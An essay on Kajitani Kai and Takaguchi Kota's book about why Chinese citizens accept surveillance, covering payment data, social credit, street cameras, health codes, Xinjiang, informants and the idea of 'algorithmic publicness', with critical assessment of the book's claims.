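# "The Happy Surveillance State": Kajitani Kai and Takaguchi Kota on why Chinese citizens accept surveillance

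## The book, its authors and what they claim

*China, the Happy Surveillance State* (幸福な監視国家・中国) is a 2019 Japanese book in which the economist Kajitani Kai and the journalist Takaguchi Kota ask why most people in China seem not to resent surveillance. They argue that most citizens accept it because it brings them convenience, economic benefit, safety and public order. They think the same bargain is spreading in Japan and the West.

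### The authors and the book

Kajitani (梶谷懐), born in Osaka Prefecture in 1970, is a professor of economics at Kobe University. He was at Renmin University of China from 1996 to 1998. He specializes in Chinese public finance and banking, and his 2011 monograph on the subject won the Ohira Masayoshi prize, according to Toyo Keizai Online's author page, *梶谷 懐*. He was still writing a column on China for Toyo Keizai's weekly magazine in July 2026.

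Takaguchi (高口康太), born in 1976, is a reporter, and some of his material is first-hand. He reached Shenzhen on 17 February 2020, four weeks after the Chinese government acknowledged the coronavirus epidemic. At a McDonald's that let no customers inside, he ordered by phone. Staff put the food on a long table at the door and moved back to a safe distance before he could collect it. He describes this in his later book on China's COVID controls and digital surveillance. Asahi Research Center recommended that book in *おすすめ書籍（番外編）* (2022), a reading list for people with business in China.

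NHK Publishing released the joint book in August 2019, some months before the pandemic. It is a 254-page *shinsho*, one of the small, inexpensive paperbacks in which Japanese specialists write for the general public. Uno Shigeki and Kajitani (2020) begin their published dialogue, *コロナ禍で問い直される「国家」と「個人」* ("The state and the individual, reconsidered in the COVID crisis"), by mentioning that the book had placed in the shinsho prize run by the magazine *Chuo Koron*. Uno, a political theorist at the University of Tokyo, had commented favourably on the book. The epidemic also made Kajitani and Takaguchi topical. The April 2020 issue of *Chuo Koron* (中央公論, 2020) carried an article by Takaguchi on China and the new pneumonia, and a conversation between Kajitani and Okamoto Takashi on whether China was a new kind of strong-arm state, built from "AI × Sinocentrism".

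The catalogue entry at Japan's National Diet Library for Kajitani and Takaguchi (2019), *幸福な監視国家・中国*, includes a short summary of the book's starting question. According to the summary, the "Skynet" surveillance system and the interception of communications are complete under Xi Jinping, and the government and large companies hold the personal data and behavioural records of the entire population. The question is why hardly any Chinese are dissatisfied. This wording is the catalogue's, not Kajitani and Takaguchi's, and it makes stronger claims than an outsider could easily establish.

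Japanese readers had particular reason to wonder why Chinese citizens accept surveillance. In *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of the surveillance society in the 21st century"), Tabata Akeo (2026) recalls that Japan linked its municipal resident registers in a national network in 2002, sharing four basic items of information about each person. Opponents called the network unconstitutional and sued in courts around the country, 35 of them in cases against the state alone. The identity card that went with it reached only about 5 per cent of the population. Chinese citizens were handing over far more information, apparently with far less protest.

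The library lists these chapter titles:

1. Is China a utopia or a dystopia?
2. How did Chinese IT companies come to control data?
3. The "well-mannered society" that has appeared in China
4. Why did the fervour for democratisation disappear?
5. "Public" and "private" in contemporary China

### What the phrase means

Kajitani (2021) restated the book's central idea two years later in *コロナ禍への監視国家中国と国民の対応* ("Surveillance-state China and its people's response to the COVID crisis"). He describes the happy surveillance state as a system of rule that uses big data to give citizens convenience and economic benefit, and uses the same data to make society more stable and secure. In his view, it combines paternalism with utilitarianism.

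Paternalism is interference with people's choices for their own good. Utilitarianism is the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total well-being. A seat belt law illustrates both. It is paternalistic because it requires drivers who would rather not wear a belt to do so for their own protection. The usual defence of the law is the utilitarian argument that the injuries it prevents, added up over all drivers, outweigh the discomfort and lost freedom.

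Now suppose the car records whether the driver has fastened the belt. The insurer gives careful drivers a discount, and the police receive the same record. The same data thus gives the driver a cheaper policy and safer roads, and gives the authorities a means of control. Kajitani has roughly this arrangement in mind, extended to a whole society. The car might also be built not to start until the belt is fastened. Writers on surveillance call this kind of device "architecture", meaning the design of a physical or digital environment that makes some actions easy and others hard without commanding anyone.

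In *"Surveillance Socialization" of China and the Role of Civil Society*, Kajitani (2019) uses "surveillance society" to mean one in which government or big companies control people's behaviour through accumulated personal information and the social architecture built from it. This is narrower than common usage. Tabata finds no settled definition in the literature, only a general notion of the powerful watching ordinary people, and the example that first comes to mind is the communist bloc with its informers. Kajitani's definition does not require informers, and it includes companies as well as the state.

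Kajitani thought the pandemic made the pattern clearer. The government sealed off Wuhan, quickly built isolation hospitals, sent in medical staff from all over the country and used data from people's phones to manage quarantine. These were paternalist measures on an enormous scale, and they were utilitarian in that Kajitani calls them clearly the best way to stop infection. But he adds that in earlier times they would have met too much resistance to be practical, even in China. In his view, then, people accept such measures only within limits, which change with the benefit they are offered.

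### Why not Orwell

The standard picture of a surveillance society comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a dictatorship whose figurehead is Big Brother. The authorities watch people through the same screens that people look at. The hero, Winston Smith, falsifies history for a living at the Ministry of Truth and keeps a forbidden diary in which he writes against Big Brother. The authorities find out, arrest him with his lover Julia, and torture him until he is obedient. The picture has lasted, and Tabata notes that the book became a bestseller again after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence in 2013 and around Donald Trump's first election.

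Kajitani told Uno that he and Takaguchi had set this model aside because they did not want readers to see Chinese surveillance as a symbol of Cold War rule by terror. They wrote about it as one case of the growing use of technology to monitor and manage citizens, which is also under way in the West and Japan.

The first of two objections to Orwell concerns the mechanism of control. Big Brother rules by fear and has to break Winston's mind because Winston knows that he is a prisoner. In the process that Kajitani describes to Uno, a system collects data on what people do, think and want, and designers adjust the environment to serve goals such as better public safety or greater wealth. People then come to behave in the approved way without being aware of it, so nobody needs to break them. Tabata cites two writers who had already developed similar ideas. The critic Azuma Hiroki, in 2002 and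 2003, described a form of power that uses people's surroundings to guide them and leaves their inner lives alone, and the philosopher Byung-Chul Han argued that people in an information society feel free rather than watched.

Kajitani and Takaguchi also object that comparing China to Orwell's Oceania lets readers in Tokyo or London blame dictatorship and conclude that their own societies don't have the problem. They want those readers to be less comfortable. This argument depends on how alike dictatorships and democracies are, and a reader could accept their account of the mechanism and still doubt it.

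### Four claims

The thesis contains four claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others:

1. Most Chinese citizens accept surveillance.
2. They accept it because it brings them convenience, safety and order.
3. Chinese history and institutions made acceptance easier.
4. The difference between China and the democracies is one of degree.

"Accept" can mean not complaining about a camera, putting up with it, or wanting more of them. The catalogue summary describes only an absence of dissatisfaction. Kajitani went further in the 2020 dialogue, where he guessed that an overwhelming majority supported the government's way of providing reassurance, including liberals who were otherwise quite critical of Xi, because the American death toll appalled them. That was an experienced observer's impression, formed when China's record looked very good beside America's, and it was about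 epidemic control, not surveillance in general. It may also reflect preference falsification, in which people state views they don't hold because their true ones are risky to state. This is a problem for any opinion survey in China.

Even if acceptance is real, people might accept surveillance out of fear, resignation or ignorance of how much the state collects, rather than because they benefit from it. Kajitani's evidence for benefit comes partly from people working in China, some of them Japanese, who told him in 2020 that the thorough controls made them feel much safer than they would in Japan. He also explains why they might feel this way. If everybody uses the health code, the phone-based colour code that governed access to places during the pandemic, then people who may be infected cannot enter a restaurant or board a train, and the rest can keep earning a living. Uno took this to mean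 that the demand comes from citizens. That may be right, but a health code in an epidemic is an unusually favourable case because the benefit is immediate and everyone can see the danger. This is not true of most of the commercial and state systems that the thesis has to cover.

The historical claim concerns intermediary bodies, the organisations that stand between the individual and the state, such as associations, local self-government and NGOs. Uno, summarising Kajitani's earlier work, says that these have traditionally been weak in China, so technology now connects the state to the individual directly. In Japan, by contrast, when the government decided in 2020 to pay every resident 100,000 yen, the money had to pass through the municipality and then the head of the household before it reached anyone else. Kajitani thinks this clumsiness is a handicap in an emergency but also limits surveillance.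 Weak intermediary bodies would explain why the Chinese systems met few obstacles, but would not by themselves explain why people liked them. To explain that, Kajitani and Takaguchi rely on their account of two kinds of publicness, civic and algorithmic.

Kajitani compares China with democracies by pointing to the contact-tracing technology that South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and eventually Japan adopted during the pandemic. He says they all followed China's lead, though with reservations about privacy. He also cites a Gallup International poll from March 2020, in which an average of 75 per cent of people across 30 countries said they would give up some of their human rights if it helped to stop the virus, although only 32 per cent said so in Japan.

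The main question is how much the reservations matter. Kajitani himself remarks that in Taiwan and South Korea, the experience of winning democracy from military dictatorships seems to act as a safeguard, because citizens there will not tolerate abuse of the data. If he is right, these countries have the same tools as China but place restraints on those who use them that China lacks. The phrase "a difference of degree" would then be accurate about the technology but rather misleading about the politics.

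### What the authors do not claim

The word "happy" in the title is easily mistaken for praise. Kajitani told Uno that he could not approve of a move towards a Chinese type of surveillance society, but was troubled that he had no good argument against it beyond a vague feeling that it was creepy. He went looking for one and, drawing on Uno's work on American pragmatism, came to argue that people who act freely come into conflict with one another, make mistakes and learn from the experience. When an algorithm determines the best course of action and everyone follows it, people have little chance to learn in this way, and Kajitani suspects that such a society has gone badly wrong, however safe it may be.

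Kajitani also doesn't suppose that the benefits reach everyone. In his 2021 article, he faults the Chinese government for giving households and small businesses almost no direct compensation during the pandemic while putting money into 5G networks and data centres. Official urban unemployment was 6.2 per cent in February 2020. Kajitani cites a bank's estimate of about 20 per cent for March, or 70 to 80 million people, more than 70 per cent of them migrant workers from the countryside, who had the weakest safety net. An old objection to utilitarianism is that a policy can raise total well-being while placing its burdens on people like these, and the article's stated aim is to get beyond utilitarianism.

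Xinjiang, the far-western region where the state has interned Uyghurs in camps, is the clearest exception to any talk of happiness. The book condemns the camps and argues that citizens should bring surveillance technology under their control. Kajitani reports that even Suzuki Ken, a reviewer who accused him and Takaguchi of endorsing the surveillance state, gave them some credit on both points. Josh Chin and Liza Lin, who published their own book on Chinese surveillance in 2022, make a similar distinction in China Leadership Monitor's *Insights Interview* (2022). They call it a misconception that digital surveillance in China is about oppression, and contrast Xinjiang with rich cities such as Hangzhou. But they say that what the Communist Party has done in Xinjiang goes "beyond what even Orwell imagined". Kajitani and Takaguchi's case against the Orwellian model therefore applies to most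 of China, but not to the people whom the state watches most closely.

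## What the surveillance systems do for citizens and to them

Kajitani and Takaguchi give one chapter of their book to how Chinese IT companies came to control data, and the next to the "well-mannered society" (お行儀のいい社会) that has appeared in China. The subjects are closely connected because much of the data officials use to keep order comes from services that people started using as customers.

### Phones, payments and credit scores

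In his later book on COVID controls, Takaguchi dates "digital China" to 2014, and Asahi Research Center summarises his reasons. Full 4G service began at the end of that year. The government had begun issuing identity cards with chips in 2004, and cards last ten years, so by then everyone aged 16 or over had one with a chip. Companies could then reach people through their phones and check who they were.

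The government also made it hard to use a phone anonymously. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, report that 130 million mobile users had still not registered under their real names in 2015. The next year the authorities ordered unregistered accounts blocked and set a deadline of 30 June 2017 for complete registration.

The two big payment services, Alibaba's Alipay and Tencent's WeChat Pay, collect data on their users, including what they buy, whom they pay and where they are. In return, users can pay at a market stall, order a meal or hail a car without cash or a bank card. Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, also used such data to produce a commercial credit score called Sesame Credit. *Sincerity Systems* (Greenfield, 2019) reproduces a phone screen showing a user's score of 773 points. A good score lets someone rent a bicycle or book a hotel room without a deposit,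 which helps people who have no credit history because they have never had a bank loan.

The state benefits too. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, gives the police legal access to user data that private companies collect. Deng and colleagues describe the "synthetic operations centres" where police combine such data with camera footage and their own case files. The first opened in Hangzhou in 2013 with Alibaba's help. In Jiayuguan, a city in Gansu province, the police reportedly assembled about 300 million items of data and used them to solve more than 460 cases of fraud and theft between 2017 and 2019.

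Takaguchi also points to a less visible use, monitoring opinion online, which the government can do with only small changes to techniques that companies developed to analyse consumers. In 2019 the hacker Victor Gevers got into the network of the state-owned China Telecom and found an archive of private chats, with names, identity numbers and locations. The company was sharing the archive with provincial and city police without having offered the users a discount in exchange.

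### Social credit

Sesame Credit is one part of the social credit system, the set of Chinese government and commercial schemes that record compliance or trustworthiness and attach rewards or penalties. The government's schemes work mostly through blacklists. In *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, Groot gives the example of Wang Sicong, a billionaire's son who failed to repay a debt. In November 2019 the authorities banned him from first-class flights, high-speed trains and luxury purchases, and put his name on a public list. About 23 million people had received similar punishments. In some places, a public screen shows a debtor's face when he is nearby.

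The data in this case is a record of default. The creditor is more likely to be repaid, and the state gets its rulings obeyed without sending anyone to seize property. Many people who have never defaulted may well think this fair. But the debtor's neighbours learn about the debt even if they are owed nothing.

The schemes are less unified than their reputation suggests. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay on social credit and finance, describes Western coverage as full of warnings about an Orwellian dystopia, some of them hyperbolic. Mue I (2024), in *Personal Data and Privacy Rights Protection in the Context of China's Social Credit System*, writes that the system reduces a person's trustworthiness to a score. That description fits Sesame Credit and local experiments such as the one in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong that gave residents points for good conduct. It does not fit the national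 blacklists, and there is no single score for every citizen. The paper also reports a common view that the system has improved public order and reduced crime. The system's effect is hard to assess because the government was also installing cameras in the same years.

### Street cameras

Hangzhou is the showcase for what cameras can do for residents. In most cities a double-parked car blocks the street until its owner comes back, but Commonweal describes how Hangzhou's cameras immediately flag the car and read its plates. Chin and Lin visited the command centre of another Hangzhou system, City Eye, which looks for litter and unlicensed street vendors. The local commander told them that his patrols had found 2,600 possible violations in six months, while City Eye had flagged 19,000. Residents get tidier streets, but the vendors, who are also citizens, lose their pitches.

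Hangzhou may not be typical. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, analyses some 76,000 notices that government offices across China posted between 2004 and May 2020 when buying surveillance equipment and services. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent from 2010 to 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment. One programme, Project Sharp Eyes, cost more than 14 billion yuan (2.1 billion dollars) in about five years. It began in 2015 and aimed to cover all key public spaces by the end of 2020. By then China had more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, according to Fortune (2020).

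Batke and Ohlberg also read the long documents attached to some notices, where officials explain why they want the equipment. Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, planned 300 facial recognition cameras in 2019 on top of more than 1,100 ordinary ones. Officials chose the locations using a list of human needs, such as food, housing, transport, health care and leisure, so that a resident would pass a camera when buying groceries or taking a child to kindergarten. They hoped for a breakthrough in "the difficult problem of how to control people".

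Xiqiao's officials also mentioned ordinary crimes such as robbery and arson. But many of the documents contain an identical passage warning that easier travel and communication allow people to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". The writers treat violent crime and unauthorised gatherings as a single problem. A resident who wants protection from robbers therefore cannot have it without a system that also helps the police stop demonstrations. Two counties in Gansu wanted software that would give everyone on camera a daily risk score, based on factors such as entering an area for the first time. Migrants and travellers would presumably score worst.

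This evidence supports one of Kajitani and Takaguchi's points, that the same equipment serves several purposes. It gives less support to the National Diet Library's summary of their book, which describes a finished system. ChinaFile found no single database and many gaps between agencies, levels of government and technologies. When Chongxin county in Gansu wanted nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

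Procurement notices are also better evidence of what officials intend than of what they achieve. An office may never install what it buys, or may use it badly, and ChinaFile could not report from inside China to find out. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a larger set of such evidence, more than 100,000 bidding documents, in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State*. They concluded that the collection of personal data, including biological data, went further than outsiders had known, and that phone-tracking devices were everywhere.

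Chin and Lin think the gaps matter less than one might expect, because state media exaggerate what the systems can do and people who believe someone is watching adjust their behaviour anyway. Some of the control would then depend on people noticing it, which is awkward for Kajitani's case against the Orwellian model.

### The health code

The health code is the clearest example of data from companies and the state producing an immediate benefit. It worked roughly as follows:

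1. A resident opened the code on a phone, usually inside Alipay or WeChat.
2. The system combined the phone's location data with records of journeys on public transport and with medical information.
3. It estimated the person's risk of infection and displayed a colour. Green meant no known risk, and yellow or red meant that the person might have been exposed, with red the more serious.
4. At the door of a restaurant or station, staff checked the colour and turned away anyone whose code was yellow or red.

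Kajitani told Uno that government data had been partly linked during the epidemic with data held by Alibaba, Tencent and other companies. The government could find and isolate people who might be infected without confining everyone else. For a while the results were impressive. Chin and Lin note that by November 2020 China had reported fewer than 87,000 cases and just over 4,600 deaths, while the United States was approaching 12 million cases and had about a quarter of a million deaths.

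This is why Kajitani thinks 2020 made the thesis of the happy surveillance state clearer. In his 2021 article, he also describes how the public mood changed. After the government admitted on 20 January 2020 that the virus was passing between people, anger at the local cover-up spread online. It grew when Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist the authorities had punished for warning about the disease, died of it on 7 February. Well-known professors and human rights lawyers signed an open letter demanding free speech. Once the controls began to work, the criticism faded.

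Kajitani's sequence fits the idea that people accept surveillance when it produces results, but some critics may have decided to keep quiet without changing their minds. He mentions that in the same February the authorities detained Chen Qiushi and Fang Bin, two citizen journalists who had been reporting from Wuhan.

The code depended on people trusting that red meant a risk of infection. In Henan province, officials gave red codes to bank depositors who had no connection with any outbreak. Several small rural banks there had frozen withdrawals in April 2022, and in June depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Many found that their codes turned red when they scanned in on arrival, which prevented them from moving around the city or protesting. The city's Communist Party discipline commission later punished five officials. It found that officials had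 given red codes to 1,317 depositors, including 871 who had not come to Zhengzhou and had only scanned a code for the city from elsewhere.

The punishments suggest that the Party regarded the affair as an abuse, or at least an embarrassment. But a few officials had been able to immobilise more than a thousand people without a court order or new technology. Depositors who wanted their savings back were trying to enforce a contract, which the social credit system is supposed to encourage.

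### Xinjiang

The bargain does not hold at all in Xinjiang. *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) describes a list the organization obtained of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, in the west of the region. A policing program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform appears to have flagged them. It collects data on residents from sensor systems around Xinjiang and alerts officials to people it classes as potential threats. Officials then assess those people, and they sent the ones on the Aksu list to "political education" camps.

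Chin and Lin describe the checkpoints that supply some of the data. Uyghurs have to scan their faces and identity cards at bazaars, hotels and banks, where guards stand ready to detain anyone the system flags as unsafe. Shoppers in Hangzhou get faster payment in exchange for their data, while Uyghur shoppers have to give up more data just to enter a market, which people in Hangzhou can do without any such exchange.

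Kajitani later argued that one can condemn the camps, as the book does, and still treat China as a society that faces some of the same problems as the West and with which dialogue is possible. His critic Suzuki, as Kajitani reads him, thinks one cannot do both.

Another difficulty is that Xinjiang's technology is not especially distinctive. ChinaFile found the same surveillance schemes elsewhere in China and concluded that Xinjiang stands apart mainly because the authorities there watch entire ethnic and religious groups. Chin and Lin saw the gap narrowing during the pandemic. Officials sealed off residential compounds, already an established tactic in Xinjiang, and the health code sorted the whole population by exposure to a virus much as the police had sorted Uyghurs by supposed exposure to extremism. People in Hangzhou are protected mostly because officials have not decided to treat them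 the same way.

### Informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist who wrote *The Sentinel State*, doubts that technology is the most important part of the system. In a 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor, he calls labour and organisation its backbone. He uses the yearbooks that most Chinese counties publish to estimate that general informants, mostly unpaid, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. He calls the estimate rough, and it excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

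Pei also estimates that only 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 per cent of the population, are on the two main watch lists. The lists include repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups, former soldiers and ethnic minorities. He warns that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the surveillance system works, because most coverage of it relies on records of equipment purchases.

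Deng and colleagues describe "grid management", under which officials divide a neighbourhood into small cells and give each one a supervisor, a police officer and assistants, who report what happens there by phone. By the end of 2016, 93 per cent of urban communities and villages had adopted it. One district of Beijing recruited hundreds of couriers as volunteers. The reports are not always reliable, since local officials may exaggerate how dirty a restaurant kitchen is to take credit for dealing with it, and leave out a protest that would make them look bad.

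Pei's figures partly support the thesis, because if the state concentrates on about one person in a hundred, most of the others may know surveillance chiefly as payments, parking and safer streets. But they may instead tolerate the system because it has left them alone, in which case they would have little reason to keep tolerating it if that changed. A neighbour who reports to the police is also unlike the unobtrusive architecture that Kajitani has in mind.

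### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Chinese law now restricts companies much more than it restricts the state. Chin and Lin rank the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 among the world's strictest on how companies handle user data, but note that it has "huge carve-outs for the government".

Rules on facial recognition from the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, in force since 1 June 2025, follow the same pattern. A business may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would do, so a resident can refuse a scan at the gate of a housing estate. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. Nobody may install the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. In other public places, including the street, cameras are allowed if public security requires them and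 a sign announces them, and people cannot refuse to be scanned there.

The government largely stopped requiring health codes in December 2022. In March 2025 the Party and government leadership issued 23 measures on social credit. It extended the system to government bodies as well as companies and individuals, called for penalties to follow published lists, and made it easier for people to clear their records. At the start of 2026 the central bank introduced a one-off amnesty in its separate credit register for people who had repaid small overdue debts. These changes limit arbitrary punishment somewhat, but they give citizens no say in what the police collect.

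### Use and consent

The systems are useful, and hundreds of millions of people use them, but using them does not necessarily mean consenting to them. Chen Wei, the founder of Taigusys, a company that sells emotion recognition technology, told the Taipei Times (2021) that ordinary Chinese people are unhappy about the technology, but that if the police want cameras in a neighbourhood, the residents have to live with them. This is one man's impression, though as a seller of the technology he had reason to claim that it was popular.

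People's use of a system is better evidence that they value it when they can easily refuse it. They can ignore Sesame Credit and pay a deposit when they rent a bicycle, so its popularity is fair evidence that they find it worth having. Refusing the health code meant giving up trains, restaurants and often work. Street cameras record everyone who walks past, including people who would have opposed them.

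## The authors' explanation of how acceptance arose

People may come to accept a system that they never had a real chance to refuse. Kajitani has done most to explain how this could have happened in China. He develops the argument in his 2019 paper on civil society, in the dialogue with Uno and in two essays from 2021. It has four steps:

1. People rank convenience and security above privacy.
2. China's intermediary bodies are weak, so technology links the state to the individual directly.
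3. The hope that China would become democratic has faded, and with it the main alternative to the present system.
4. "Public" and "private" relate differently in China. People who pursue their own interests there do not create a public that can hold the government to account, so public order has to come from somewhere else.

### The four steps

Kajitani states the first step cautiously, writing in his 2019 abstract that "there seems to be a kind of utilitarian idea" behind acceptance, one that puts convenience and security before privacy. He thinks people in the West share this idea, so he doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between acceptance there and in China. A shared preference cannot explain why China has gone further than other countries, so the explanation has to come from the other three steps, which all concern conditions in China.

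The claim about intermediary bodies comes from a standard view of Western politics, which Uno summarises, that civic publicness grows in the space these bodies open up between individuals and the state. Kajitani uses "civic publicness" (市民的公共性) to mean the process by which citizens debate common affairs and bind government through public opinion, parliament and law. He has long argued that it is hard to achieve in China.

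Calling Chinese civil society "weak" may be misleading, however. *Will There Be a Civil Society in the Xi Jinping Era?*, an article in the Made in China Journal, describes a disagreement among researchers. Some see the harshest crackdown since 1989, while others stress that voluntary organisations in China have always had to negotiate with an authoritarian state. On either view, organisations exist and the government works to contain them, so their weakness is partly a result of the system Kajitani wants to explain, as well as a cause of it.

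The link between state and individual is also not very direct, because many neighbourhood supervisors and informants stand between them. According to The Signal's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei attributes the Communist Party's firm hold on power chiefly to its ability to spy on citizens constantly. If he is right, the Party could stay in power even if people were unhappy with surveillance.

In the title of the book's fourth chapter, Kajitani and Takaguchi ask why the fervour for democratisation disappeared. The events of 1989 are part of the background. In an article on Chinese theories of civil society, Ishii Tomoaki (2019) recalls that trade unions, the Catholic Church and citizens' forums in Eastern Europe built up power from below and resisted the party-state together. Their success revived the idea of civil society around the world. In China, the army had crushed the Tiananmen Square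 protests a few months before the Berlin Wall fell.

Kajitani writes in his essays that Chinese liberals were in a very difficult position in 2020, because the government's success against the virus had made the West look like a poor model. Wang Hui, a leading thinker of China's New Left, praised the campaign as a "people's war", Mao's term for mass mobilisation by peasants and workers. Kajitani considers this deceptive because migrant workers bore so much of the burden. He also criticises liberals such as Xu Jilin, who wants to defend universal values by reworking the Confucian idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". Kajitani thinks such liberals leave economics out of their universal values, so they have little to say about inequality and little to say to people whom technology has made richer and safer.

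This helps to explain why the liberals lost the argument, but they were also not free to argue their case. In the second of his 2021 essays, written for the literary magazine *Gunzo*, Kajitani himself says that the talk of a people's war was accompanied by an excessive suppression of civic publicness. People may still have hoped for democracy after they stopped saying so.

The last step concerns "public" and "private", the terms in the fifth chapter's title. In his 2019 paper, Kajitani asks how a society can combine publicness with a civil society based on the pursuit of private interest. Uno describes the Western ideal, in which people reconcile their different interests and beliefs among themselves without the state stepping in. Kajitani doesn't expect this to check surveillance in China. He describes Xi's government as stimulating people's economic desires while becoming more authoritarian.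 A shopkeeper can therefore profit from digital payments without gaining any say over who sees the records.

### The two diagrams

Kajitani calls the order that arises instead "algorithmic publicness" (アルゴリズム的公共性). This order comes from collecting citizens' data and adjusting services and environments to it, without debate. He showed Uno two diagrams of how algorithmic publicness relates to civic publicness, and the first appears in the book.

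The first diagram has three parts. One is everyday life, where people decide mostly by intuition and rules of thumb. Another is a system based on instrumental rationality, which means reasoning about the most efficient means to a given goal. A navigation app, for example, finds the fastest route to a destination the user has already chosen. The third is a system based on meta-rationality, which means reasoning about whether the goals themselves are right. Parliaments, governments and NGOs belong to this system, at least when they work as they should.

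Civic publicness connects everyday life with the meta-rational system. Public opinion constrains the government, and the government makes law, meaning general rules that apply to everyone. Algorithmic publicness connects everyday life with the instrumental system. People supply data, the system sorts them into groups, and they get tailored services.

The two systems are also connected. Algorithms give the government tools for ruling efficiently, and the law restrains the algorithms. Kajitani's example of such a law is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. He calls this arrangement a harmony between civic publicness and algorithms. In such a society, citizens can decide together which judgements to leave to AI and which information to give to the state or companies such as Google.

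The second diagram has the same parts, but rule by algorithm has expanded. Parliament still passes laws and the government is still formally legitimate, but democracy exists only in form. Algorithms and architecture have become the real law because they determine what people can do, and they steer a growing range of behaviour.

### Who may enter a restaurant

Suppose a city has an outbreak and wants to keep infected people out of restaurants. Under the first diagram, the city's representatives debate whether the danger justifies turning people away. They pass a rule that sets which data a health code may use, how long officials may keep that data, and how someone with the wrong colour can appeal. Programmers then build the code, and staff check it at the door. A diner who finds the rule too strict can complain to a newspaper or vote for someone else.

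In the second diagram, the diner shows the same code at the same door. If there is a law, it only authorises "necessary measures". The effective rule is the threshold at which green turns to yellow, which an official or engineer can change overnight. Diners learn to avoid places that might affect their colour, and eventually do so almost without thinking.

A diner with a green code could not normally tell which of these cities she was in. She would find out if her code were wrong, or if someone used it for another purpose, as officials in Henan did with the bank depositors' codes.

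The Henan case also shows that the second diagram is incomplete. Kajitani gives the algorithms "substantive control", but in China the Party ultimately chooses their goals, and the companies that run many of the systems have to obey it. Kajitani reports in *Gunzo* that the authorities began to tighten their grip on Alibaba and Tencent in late 2020, and that Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025 for the government's "common prosperity" programme. The diagram may describe China less well than it describes a danger facing democracies, where people could hand over control without quite intending to.

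The restaurant also had a person at the door, and Oya Takehiro (2021), in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and government without persons"), considers what happens without one. Oya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, discusses a Chinese system that photographs pedestrians who cross on a red light, identifies them from police records and shows their names and faces on a public screen. The fine is reportedly only a few hundred yen. But Oya imagines someone who has just crossed and turns back to help an old man who has fallen. A police officer would overlook the offence, but an automatic system might not. People also lose the chance to draw attention to an unjust rule by deliberately breaking it. These losses can occur even when the algorithm works perfectly and the rule is sensible.

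### China, Japan and the West

Oya cites Kajitani and Takaguchi's book and agrees with its main comparison. He thinks Chinese government is not fundamentally alien to Japan or the West, because it tries to enforce the law efficiently and the law is meant to make people happy. He sees the difference as China's willingness to remove human elements such as lying and disobedience without hesitation.

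Some people in democracies want similar things. The reviewer who described Hangzhou's parking cameras in China Law & Policy's *Book Review* (2023) was thinking of a street in Queens, New York, where a double-parked car can trap a school bus full of children. In Japan, Tabata mentions Saito Motoaki's 2015 proposal to end crime and accidents by putting cameras all over the streets and on every person. Miyata Hiroaki, another Japanese writer, proposes a "data resonance society" that would use as much data as possible to find what is best for each individual, and he saw the pandemic as the time to start building it.

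Japan nevertheless responded differently from China and Taiwan in 2020. Taiwan linked the distribution of masks to personal accounts, so officials could see at once who had not received any. The Japanese government sent two cloth masks to each household, and in early June some areas were still waiting. Kajitani traces this difference to the household register, which Japan carried over from the premodern family system into its modern administration. Other East Asian countries modernised later and under colonial rule, which made it easier to set up systems that recorded individuals. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments extended these systems during long periods of civil war or martial law.

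Japan has strong intermediary bodies, but Kajitani does not credit its slower progress towards surveillance to a healthy civil society. During the state of emergency, groups of self-appointed enforcers harassed restaurants and pachinko parlours that stayed open, and drivers with number plates from other prefectures. They acted without orders from the state, so in one sense they were civil society. But Kajitani sees in them the exclusiveness of the old village, and he doubts that the Japanese could hold a reasoned debate about how much surveillance to allow. Strong intermediary bodies can thus obstruct surveillance without producing civic publicness, so their weakness in China is a less complete explanation of acceptance there than it first appears.

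Kajitani thinks the deeper reason for Japanese resistance to surveillance is that the war and its aftermath left people with a shared fear of giving information to the state. He worries that this protection is weakening because more and more people are tired of hearing about the war.

Kajitani is also careful about the Gallup poll, in which 93 per cent of Italians were willing to give up some rights to stop the virus and the Japanese were the least willing of all. He suspects that Europeans took the question to be about staying at home, while the Japanese imagined Chinese-style censorship and rejected it, so he does not conclude that the Japanese care more about rights. His guess is plausible, but it weakens the poll as evidence for his own thesis. If Italians were agreeing to a temporary limit on their movements, they had not accepted anything like the Chinese bargain.

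By the time of the *Gunzo* essay, Kajitani was putting more weight on cultural difference. He uses a chart based on the World Values Survey. It shows that people in "Confucian" societies tend to favor survival over self-expression more than people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe do, with Japan about halfway between. He writes that Western governments had to reconcile infection control with freedom, while China sacrificed freedom without hesitation, and he calls this a gap in cultural values. That is hard to square with his 2019 statement that nobody could clearly separate Chinese from Western acceptance.

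Kajitani points out, however, that China and Taiwan are in almost the same place on the chart's scale from survival to self-expression. If so, these values cannot explain why Taiwanese citizens, unlike Chinese citizens, can stop their government from abusing data. Political institutions are a more likely explanation.

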